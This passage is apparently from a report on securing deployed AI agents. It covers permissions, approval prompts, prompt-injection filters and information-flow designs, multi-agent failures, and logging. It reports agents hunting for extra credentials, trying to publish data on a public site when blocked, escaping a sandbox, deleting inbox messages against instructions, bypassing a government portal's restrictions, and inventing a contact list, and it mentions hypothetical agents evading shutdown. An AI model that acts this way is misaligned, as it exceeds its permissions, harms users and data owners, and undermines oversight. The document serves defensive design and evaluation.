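| Spending and rate limits | An error repeats many times | Payment system or tool connection | Legitimate work stops on busy days | The harm stays below the limit |
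| Backup and rollback | Staff notice damage late | After the action | Storage and regular tests | Nobody can recall leaked data |

### Identity and narrow permissions

If several agents share a service account, the log shows only that the account made a change. Even when investigators work out which agent did it, they may not know who is accountable for that agent. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identity tied to a named owner. An agent that serves many people also needs a record of who requested each task.

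Reid and colleagues think existing standards are mature enough for this within one organisation, and recommend adding agents to the system that already manages staff identities. Standards specifically for agents are less settled. NIST's February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* invites comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation.

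Once each agent has its own identity, the company can set its permissions separately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend issuing credentials just in time for privileged actions and letting them expire when the job is done. The helpdesk agent could get permission to change one group for five minutes instead of a permanent right to change every group. Anyone who stole that credential would have little time to use it.

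Narrow permissions work only if the agent can't find credentials that grant broader ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The company deploying the agent therefore has to remove old keys from any files the agent can read. The agencies also want operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

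### Why a check at start-up can become unsafe

Suppose a support agent starts work at 9:00. The system confirms that the agent may open customer accounts and stores the answer. At 9:30, an administrator withdraws the permission because of a suspicious alert. At 9:45, an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools requests an account, and the system opens it because it relies on the stored answer, which was correct at 9:00 but has been out of date since 9:30.

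A stored authorisation decision can become unsafe even if nobody changes the agent's permissions, because the agent may since have read a stranger's message or started working for a different customer. The agencies recommend that a central policy service check identity and authorisation at every request. Reid and colleagues add that withdrawing a permission should interrupt work already under way.

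The policy service has to check the requester and the target as well as the agent. A refund agent always has permission to issue refunds, so if the service checked only the agent's identity, an agent tricked into misusing that permission (a "confused deputy") could refund anyone. The service should also confirm that this customer paid for this order and hasn't already been refunded.

These checks add a delay, and someone has to decide what the agent does when the policy service is down. Letting it continue without checks would remove the control during an outage that an attacker may have caused. The agencies' general advice is that agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

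Checking each action separately can miss a harmful combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

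To catch such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When they used it to block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can follow data only through tools that report what they read and write, so a company would have to adapt its tools first.

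### Approved tools, destinations and isolation

An allow list names the tools an agent may use. The agencies recommend listing approved versions too, since an update can change what a tool does. One broad entry can make the rest pointless. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command.

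A similar list can restrict where the agent sends data. In one case at Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. A network rule would also have stopped it, regardless of the agent's intentions. But if engineers approve the site because the agent needs to download code from it, the agent may also be able to upload files there.

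Isolation puts the agent on a separate computer or part of the network to keep failures from spreading. The agencies also recommend that isolated agents have no write access to logs, which would have protected the firewall logs in their patching scenario. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because engineers have to configure each new capability, and says that giving the agent network access weakens the isolation.

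OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026 through an internal service they were allowed to use. An analyst should therefore treat every service that an isolated agent can contact as part of the barrier, and check what that service can reach.

### Who decides what needs approval

The agencies state that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval. If the agent decided, one mistake could cause both a wrong action and a failure to request approval for it. For example, an agent that wrongly classifies a folder as unused will also have no reason to request approval before deleting it. An attacker who has hijacked the agent could tell it that the deletion is routine, so that it skips the request.

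*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. As with Replit's agent, a written instruction was no substitute for a harness that blocks unapproved calls to the delete tool.

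Agents can still be useful judges of when to ask for more help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which agents checked in with users more often as tasks became more complex. A sensible rule would let agents add requests for approval but never remove them.

Operators also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A rule such as "ask before any refund above $50" avoids much of this problem because the harness can apply it without judging whether the refund is risky.

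### How well people review agents' requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

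The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual prompts with its own automated check. Even so, real reviewers would have to be several times more careful than these testers before a company could rely on them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so people may pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command late in a long series.

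*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear (some reports involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

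Better approval prompts seem to help, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
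| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. After statistical adjustment, the 95% interval for the last step runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so its benefit is uncertain. Reviewers at work may do worse than the volunteers because unsafe requests are much rarer there and people may stop expecting them.

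If a support agent handles 10,000 messages a month and makes three tool calls for each, reviewing every call at 33 seconds per approval would take about 275 hours a month, more than one full-time job. If only 200 larger refunds needed approval, reviewing them would take less than two hours a month.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company slows the agent down, pauses less important work or adds reviewers. They also suggest putting known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which is much better evidence of how well review works than the number of approvals. Reviewers also need the power to stop the agent so they can act on the problems they notice.

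People can also set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action blocked 39.6% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action.

The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. It isn't clear why they approved more readily than the other participants, and they had nothing real at stake. "Never" rules blocked every excessive action they covered. For an action that the agent's job doesn't require, an operator should generally choose "never" instead of adding another prompt.

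Automated approval can take over some routine decisions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

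### Limits and rollback

A spending limit reduces the damage from an error that repeats. If an outdated policy page leads the support agent to issue 500 wrong refunds of $30, the company loses $15,000. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the agent can issue only 33 of them a day. The limit should be set in the payment system rather than in the agent's instructions.

Limits do little to prevent losses that stay just below them. Someone who takes $900 a day can collect $27,000 in a month. An attacker could also deliberately use up the limit to make honest customers wait. Similar limits can cover the number of tool calls or sub-agents, and the agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt unusually long tasks.

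Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of an agent or restoring the records it changed, and the two are easy to confuse. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. This changes what the agent does next but doesn't repair the records. For that, the company needs backups that the agent can't alter and staff who have practised restoring them.

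Restoring a whole database also erases the correct entries that staff have made since the backup. With a separate record of the agent's changes, staff can undo only what the agent did. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cancellation window, which may be the most practical option for payments. If refunds wait until the next morning, staff can easily cancel a wrong one before it is paid. After that, they have to ask the customer to return the money. These measures cannot undo a leak, so the earlier controls have to prevent it.

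### Filters that try to detect prompt injection

A company can defend against prompt injection in two broad ways. It can try to detect planted instructions before the agent reads them, or it can design the system to limit what untrusted text can make the agent do, even if nobody detects it. Detection filters are easier to add because the agent itself doesn't have to change.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated 15 filters on material from three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, while τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a language model, so Liu could be certain which tool outputs were harmless. The results for four of the filters are below.

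| Filter | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA | Harmless τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 80.3% |

The detection rates assume a setting at which each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. The last column uses each filter's default setting, so a company might not get both results with the same setting. A task counts as stopped in that column if the filter flags any of the task's harmless outputs. In one AgentDojo task, PIGuard flagged a message that said only that the password had been updated.

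PIGuard did best on BIPIA and almost worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and Liu concludes that filters work mainly on text in the same form as their training data. A company should therefore test a filter on its own agent's tool outputs instead of trusting a published score. Liu used fixed attacks from public collections, so the detection rates are upper limits on how often the filters would catch an attacker who adapts to them.

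Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tool outputs contain an injection, and the filter catches 82% of the injections while wrongly flagging 1% of the other outputs. It raises 82 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one in 13 alarms is real, so a person who has to review each one may soon start dismissing them.

### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

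*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data by whether it is trusted and who may see it. The labels follow the data through each step. If untrusted text could have influenced the choice of a consequential action, such as a payment, the harness blocks that action.

On its own, this rule would stop an agent from doing much after reading an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text where the main model can't see it. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer questions about it. The main model can pass the answer to a tool without reading it. An instruction hidden in an email might make the second model summarise the email wrongly, but that model can't send money.

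Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| System | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
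| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policy checks stopped the attacks in both systems, and the agent stayed more useful with FIDES in every area except travel. Even so, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. A stronger model, o1, completed more tasks under the same checks, so current models may lose less of their usefulness.

The zeros exclude a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, including some that only changed the wording of an answer. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. A company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, and if it wrongly labels a source as trusted, the checks won't stop an attack from that source.

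Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, question whether such designs track information completely enough, pointing out that FIDES deliberately ignores some indirect ways secrets can influence an action. They built an agent on a system whose labelling rules come with computer-checked proofs. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its checks always on. CaMeL, an earlier design, completed 66.7% without policy checks and 37.5% with them.

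Across three models, attacks on the new agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The completion figures are less precise because they come from 16 tasks, each run three times. The new agent's figure has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could complete such tasks only because its plan could mark the file as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed that option, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do the legitimate version of the task. No rule based on where text comes from can distinguish a false bill from a genuine one if the user has told the agent to pay whatever the bill says.

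The detection rates and attack counts measure different things, so they can't be compared exactly. But an attack that gets past a filter can use all of the agent's powers, while a design like FIDES restricts those powers in advance. For an agent that can move money or private data, such a design should be the main defence, with a filter as an inexpensive extra layer.

### A support agent that issues refunds

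Suppose an online shop wants an agent to read customer messages, look up accounts and issue refunds. The shop receives 10,000 messages a month, which lead to 400 refunds of up to $50 and 200 larger ones. It could assign the controls like this.

| Control | Setting for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, with the customer and ticket number recorded for every action |
| Permissions | Read access to one customer's orders, which expires when the ticket closes |
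| Authorisation | Before each refund, the payment system checks who placed the order, what they paid and whether they have already had a refund |
| Tools and destinations | Order lookup, refund and reply only, with replies going to the address on the account and refunds to the original card |
| Isolation | A model without tools reads the message and fills in a form with the order number and one of six reasons |
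| Approval | A person approves refunds above $50, and sees the customer's claim and refund history |
| Limits | One automatic refund per customer each month, and $1,000 a day in total |
| Rollback | Refunds wait until the next morning, when staff check the total and a sample |

Most injections would now achieve little. If a message tells the agent to send another customer's data to a stranger, the agent can't comply, because it has no access to that data and can't write to the stranger. The model that reads the message can also be allowed to draft the reply, because planted text would affect only a message to the account holder.

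A false claim is harder to stop. A customer who falsely reports a missing parcel will still give a valid order number and an acceptable reason. As with the false bill in the banking test, the agent's job is to act on the contents of the message. If 3% of the small refunds are undeserved and average $30, the shop loses about $360 a month.

Reviewers will miss some of the larger false claims. If ten of the 200 are false and reviewers approve 24% to 55% of those, as the volunteers did with the best and worst prompts, two to six will get through. Those rates come from a very different setting, so the shop should replace them with rates it measures using its own planted errors.

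The worst plausible loss from automatic refunds is $1,000 a day. If the morning check fails and only a weekly audit finds the problem, the loss could reach $7,000. The privacy risk is harder to express in money. Someone who has taken over a customer's email account could learn what that customer ordered, and the shop couldn't undo the disclosure. The permissions limit each leak to one customer if the system matches tickets to accounts correctly.

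A named manager would have to accept the residual risk, which is a few hundred dollars a month in undeserved small refunds, some larger ones that reviewers miss, a possible loss of $7,000 in a bad week, and occasional disclosure of one customer's orders. Because the disclosures would harm customers, the shop should compare how many are likely with how many occur when human staff answer the same messages.

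The agent would still go beyond the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. To follow that advice, the shop could limit the agent to general questions about its refund policy and leave accounts and payments to staff. If the shop wants the full version of the agent, it should wait to launch it until the order system can restrict the agent's access to one customer at a time. Without that restriction, an attacker who hijacks the agent through a single ticket could expose every customer's orders.

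## Assessing systems of several agents and agents from other organisations

The online shop planned its controls for one agent serving human customers. But the shop might soon add an agent that checks stock, or a customer might send their own agent to ask for a refund. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents can be unsafe together, because some failures arise only when agents interact.

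### What separate tests miss

Suppose five agents check every payment for fraud, and each misses one fraudulent payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss only one fraudulent payment in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same payments, all five miss one in ten, so the four extra agents catch no additional fraud.

Testing each agent separately gives a miss rate of 10% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the analyst has to give all five agents the same payments and count how often they fail together. Including new kinds of fraud also helps. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar schemes but all accept a new one, they probably share a weakness.

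Separate tests also miss what happens to an error after it leaves an agent. Suppose the first of four agents makes a mistake, and each of the other three independently has a probability *d* of catching it:

P(the mistake gets through) = (1 − d)³

If *d* is 50%, about one mistake in eight gets through, and if *d* is 10%, 73% do. Tests that give an agent only correct input can't measure *d*, but the analyst can plant a plausible error at the start and follow it through the whole system. For a supply chain, Reid and colleagues suggest measuring the total cost of one wrong number and how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to it.

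### Six failure modes

The 2025 report describes six failure modes in systems where one organisation controls all the agents. Its examples are invented, so evidence for these failure modes has to come from other work.

| Failure mode | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units in a chart as 105,000, and other agents order materials, book overtime and reserve trucks to match | Laboratory tests and a public experiment |
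| Inter-agent communication failure | A power grid agent calls a substation "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A communications agent tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout | A study of failures in multi-agent systems |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud agents built on one model all miss a scheme that uses unfamiliar wording | Tests of more than 350 models |
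| Conformity bias | Agents planning a product launch agree with a colleague that favours social media, and ignore trade shows | Laboratory tests |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders large numbers of retro game consoles while another raises their price by 250%, so few people buy them | Little separate evidence |
| Mixed motive dynamics | A cash-flow agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so a stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases | Simulations |

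Communication failures have the most direct evidence. In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification, accounted for roughly a third of the failures. The usual remedy is to replace free text with a form that has required fields. If a travel agent receives a booking form with no departure airport, it can ask for one instead of guessing. But a form would not have prevented the second blackout, because "stable" can also mean two different things in a form.

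On cascading failures, the 2026 report cites Barrak's test of a system in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

A cascade also occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. The error only wasted time, but the case shows that using models from different companies doesn't always stop an error from spreading.

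Different models can also share mistakes from the start. Kim and colleagues (cited by Reid and colleagues) compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Using several models therefore helps, but much less than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

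The evidence for conformity comes mainly from controlled tests. In one set of debates, adding one persuasive agent that argued for a false answer reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. That agent was designed to mislead the group, so ordinary disagreements may do less damage. A simple precaution is to have every agent answer before it can see the others' answers.

Theory of mind here means an agent's ability to work out what other agents know and will do. It is the hardest of the six to establish as a separate failure, and the 2026 report treats it as a cause of communication failures. The distinction can still be useful. In the console example, both agents received the same correct forecast and neither misread a message, but each failed to consider what the other would do. An analyst can test for this by asking each agent to predict the others' next actions and comparing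 the predictions with what they do.

Mixed motives are the easiest to look for without running a test, because the analyst can compare the agents' targets. The stock agent aims to keep products available, and the cash-flow agent aims to keep little money tied up in stock. Both can meet their targets while the company loses its discounts for large orders. The experimental evidence comes from more artificial settings. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models sharing a resource such as a fishery usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

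### How common connected agents are

The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 report, which included online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, often had several agents but still rarely built systems to link them. The main exception was coding, where one agent may start others to work on parts of a task. Some customer service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The sample was small, since the report names only ten people consulted about industry practice.

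Later surveys suggest that this is changing. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) reported in September that 25% of organisations had deployed multi-agent systems, up from 6% across the previous two quarters. The true increase may be smaller, because KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) appears to give 6% as the share of organisations developing such systems and to count another 9% separately as "orchestrating" agents. The orchestrating group had doubled to 18% by June, according to CFO Dive. Many of the uses were internal, such as automating work across departments, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents from different companies interact.

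Agents can also affect one another through a shared document, calendar or codebase, even if nobody deliberately connected them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents made their own message board in an internal service. An inventory should therefore list every place where one agent can leave something that another will read.

### Three governance settings

The 2026 report sorts systems by the minimum governance that their interacting agents share, which determines how much of each system an analyst can examine and who can fix a problem.

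| Setting | What the analyst can inspect | Controls within reach | Who must act on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | All the agents, their instructions, connections and logs | Permissions, handoff forms, tests of the whole system, and a shutdown that also stops sub-agents | Mostly the organisation itself, with help from its AI vendors |
| Several organisations share rules | Its own agents, the rules, and any records the others agree to share | Limits on its own agents, and the choice of whether to take part | The other participants and whoever runs the shared platform |
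| No common authority exists | Its own agents, and what other agents visibly do | Narrow tools, spending caps, and refusal to deal with unverified agents | Standards bodies, operators of public infrastructure and governments |

An organisation can easily put its system in the wrong row. The online shop expects human customers, so it might assume that it governs every agent involved. But if a customer uses an AI browser or a personal agent, the system includes an agent that the shop can't inspect. Asking customers to declare their agents won't fully solve this, because the shop can't enforce it and capable agents increasingly pass the tests that websites use to keep bots out.

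A system can also move to a different row while running. Suppose a buyer's agent is negotiating in a marketplace, and a seller sends it a link to continue the discussion elsewhere. If the agent follows the link, the marketplace's rules and monitoring may no longer apply. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which a prompt injection led an agent to accept messages through an outside chat service. A list of permitted connections would block such a move, and a test should include a seller that tries it.

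### One purchase in three settings

In an example from the 2026 report, a company authorises its agent to negotiate a purchase of server hardware for up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, such as $15,000.

In the first case, one company runs both agents, and its research department is buying servers from its IT division. The mistake is a nuisance, but the company can cancel the sale and return the servers to stock.

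In the report's version, the seller is another company in an online marketplace. By the time the manager notices, the seller may have shipped the servers or turned away other buyers. The buyer can't reverse the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

If the agent finds the seller on the open web, the two companies share no rules. The buyer may not know which company the seller's agent represents, or whether any servers exist. If the seller refuses to cancel, no marketplace can decide the dispute, and a court can help only if the buyer can find out whom to sue.

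| Practice | One company | Marketplace | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: who caused the outcome | Both agents' logs are within reach | Each company holds part of the record | The seller's identity may be impossible to verify |
| Authorisation: who permitted the deal | The company checks the limit and can cancel | The buyer checks the limit, but cancellation depends on shared rules | The buyer checks the limit, but may have no way to cancel |
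| Oversight: who can watch and intervene | Staff can stop both agents | Staff can stop their own agent, and the marketplace can monitor all participants | Staff can stop only their own agent |
| Evaluation: whether the system is fit for use | The company tests both agents together | The participants hold joint tests | The company tests its agent against simulated hostile sellers |

### Attribution across organisations

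Even inside one company, investigators may not be able to tell from a log which step caused a failure, and sometimes no single step did. The server purchase is fairly easy to diagnose if the log records which limit the agent used. If it records only the price, investigators may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored its instructions.

In the marketplace, the seller's log contains an acceptance at $15,000, but the change to the limit appears only in the buyer's records. Tang and Saadé argue that investigators need to know which agent acted, under what authority, with which tools and through what chain of delegation. A login record usually contains only some of this information.

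To join the two companies' records, the marketplace needs a shared way to identify agents and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company can also sign its part of the log cryptographically. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits the company to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true.

Even a complete record may not determine who must pay. Tang and Saadé find that the law on contracts, product liability and people acting for others gives only partial guidance on harm caused by agents. The marketplace should therefore state in its terms whether a seller can rely on an agent's acceptance when the buyer has already lowered the limit.

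On the open web, a buyer may be able to trace a seller only to a name that the seller stops using the next day. A good reputation is weak evidence because one seller can create many agents that recommend one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Payment companies can solve part of this problem. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase, but it doesn't show whether the seller is trustworthy.

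### Authorisation, oversight and evaluation

The buyer's company can prevent the overspending in all three settings by checking the current limit just before the agent commits. It could also require a person to approve purchases above a certain price. In the marketplace, both agents can also send their owners a structured summary of the terms before the deal, and the marketplace can hold the deal for a cooling-off period, which gives two more chances to catch the mistake.

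The summary is useful only if both companies use its words to mean the same thing. A seller might record "delivery" when the servers leave the warehouse, while the buyer takes it to mean that they have arrived. The marketplace can define such terms for everyone, but companies that meet on the open web have to agree on them for each deal.

Marketplace oversight has to cover harm that a single company cannot see on its own. If several sellers' agents learn that rivals match every price cut and often follow price rises, they may settle on high prices without exchanging a message. A buyer sees only an expensive server, and the sellers have little reason to investigate because they profit. The marketplace's operator can look for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved, though similar prices can also have an innocent cause, such as a rise in the cost of chips.

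The company that runs both agents can test them in a sandbox by lowering the limit halfway through a negotiation. A test of the buyer's agent with a fixed limit would miss the fault. In the marketplace, the participants would have to run this test together. If they won't, the buyer can use copies of its own agent as sellers, but agents built by other companies may negotiate very differently.

Tests for the open web are weaker still, because a seller's agent may behave well until the stakes are high. The results also go out of date as new agents appear and existing ones adapt. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems.

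They describe two ways to operate under this assumption. A company can restrict its agent to a narrow job, or give it more freedom and rely on voluntary standards that let agents verify one another. For the server purchase, a restricted agent would collect quotes and leave the order to staff. This saves less time, but it is the more realistic choice for now because much of the verification infrastructure is immature. Technical standards for agent identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The 2026 report suggests that a standards body with government funding could issue them, but finds that none does.

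### Evidence for failures between organisations

There are already real cases of some cross-organisation risks. Researchers counted 506 prompt injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source, though the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. The best evidence on pricing comes from older software that didn't use language models. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. This shows that automated pricing can raise margins in a real market without direct communication between the algorithms.

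Language model agents have also converged on high prices, but in simulations. Other laboratory work suggests that they are poor at recognising a dishonest partner. In a test based on the party game Werewolf, the agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. This result is a good reason to include a lying seller in the tests, but the figure can't be used as a fraud rate because a seller in a real negotiation has different information and incentives.

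The most severe failures in the 2026 report are hypothetical. They include agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, groups of agents that gain control of the registries others rely on, and shopping agents that destabilise a market by all switching suppliers at once. Reid and colleagues state that agents have not taken over or created the infrastructure they depend on at scale. However, there are early signs of a shift towards agent-made tools. The UK AI Security Institute found that the share of servers offering tools to agents that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI-written tools aren't necessarily malicious, but a buyer's agent may depend on software that no person has carefully reviewed.

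Reid and colleagues argue for building shared identity systems and emergency stops now, because adding them would be much harder once large numbers of agents depend on existing arrangements. The case for emergency stops across many platforms rests largely on hypothetical failures. Shared identity systems are easier to justify, since they would help companies today, for example by letting a company find out who sold it servers.

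## Monitoring agents in use and responding to incidents

A company can record what its own agent does, though it usually can't inspect another organisation's agent. It needs the records to notice a failure and work out what to repair. It also has to notice when the deployment has changed so much that the risk analysis no longer describes it.

### What to record

Suppose an employee discovers that she can open the payroll folder. The folder's log shows that the helpdesk agent's account added her to a group at 10:42. Investigators would need several other records to explain that entry.

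| Record | Entry in this case | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, its owner and the employee who sent the ticket | Who asked for the change and who is responsible for the agent |
| Versions | The model and harness in use that day | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions and the full ticket | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
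| Material read | The help page as it was at 10:41 | Whether the page was outdated or contained planted text |
| Tool calls | The request to change the group, and the system's reply | Which step was wrong |
| Permissions | A right to edit groups, granted at 10:40, with no approval required | Whether a control failed or worked as configured |
| Output | A message telling the employee that she has access | What the agent told people |
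| Changes elsewhere | Group members before and after, and files opened since | What to undo, and who has seen the data |

The system that grants the access has to record the permissions entry at that time. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, points out that a least-privilege policy doesn't prove that an agent had least privilege when an incident happened. The help page needs a saved copy because someone may have edited it since. Because the entries will be spread across several systems, they should all carry the same task number.

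Goli would record less for an agent that only summarises public documents. Detailed logs collect personal data and sometimes passwords, so a company should restrict who can read them and eventually delete them, but not too soon. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency affected, heard about it on 10 September, 12 weeks later. An organisation that kept its logs for only 30 days would already have deleted those from the day of the incident.

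### Complete logs that are hard to interpret

Investigators can have every record in the table and still not know why the agent acted. The log shows that the agent read the help page and then changed the group, but the page may not have caused the change, because the agent had also read the ticket and perhaps a note in its memory. Staff can repeat the task without the help page and see whether the agent still picks the wrong group. They would need to repeat it several times because the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

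The quantity of data is another problem. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one every 30 seconds would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

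An AI monitor can read an agent's full log, but planted text that misleads the agent might mislead the monitor too. A company can add a few fixed rules for events that should never happen, such as a helpdesk agent changing the payroll group. These rules work regardless of why the agent acted.

Fixed rules don't catch harm done entirely through permitted actions. Saul advises teams to write down in advance where a compromise could look like normal behaviour. For the online shop's support agent, one such place is just below the $50 limit for automatic refunds. A sudden rise in refunds of $48 or $49 would justify an alert, even though the agent is allowed to make each one.

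### Why agents should not be able to alter their logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that compromised agents can alter logs. An agent could also destroy evidence when no attacker is involved. If someone asks it to free up disk space, it may delete old logs because they are the largest files.

The harness should send each log entry immediately to a separate system, where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. An agent that can run its own programs might interfere with the harness before an entry is sent, so the tools the agent uses should also keep their own logs.

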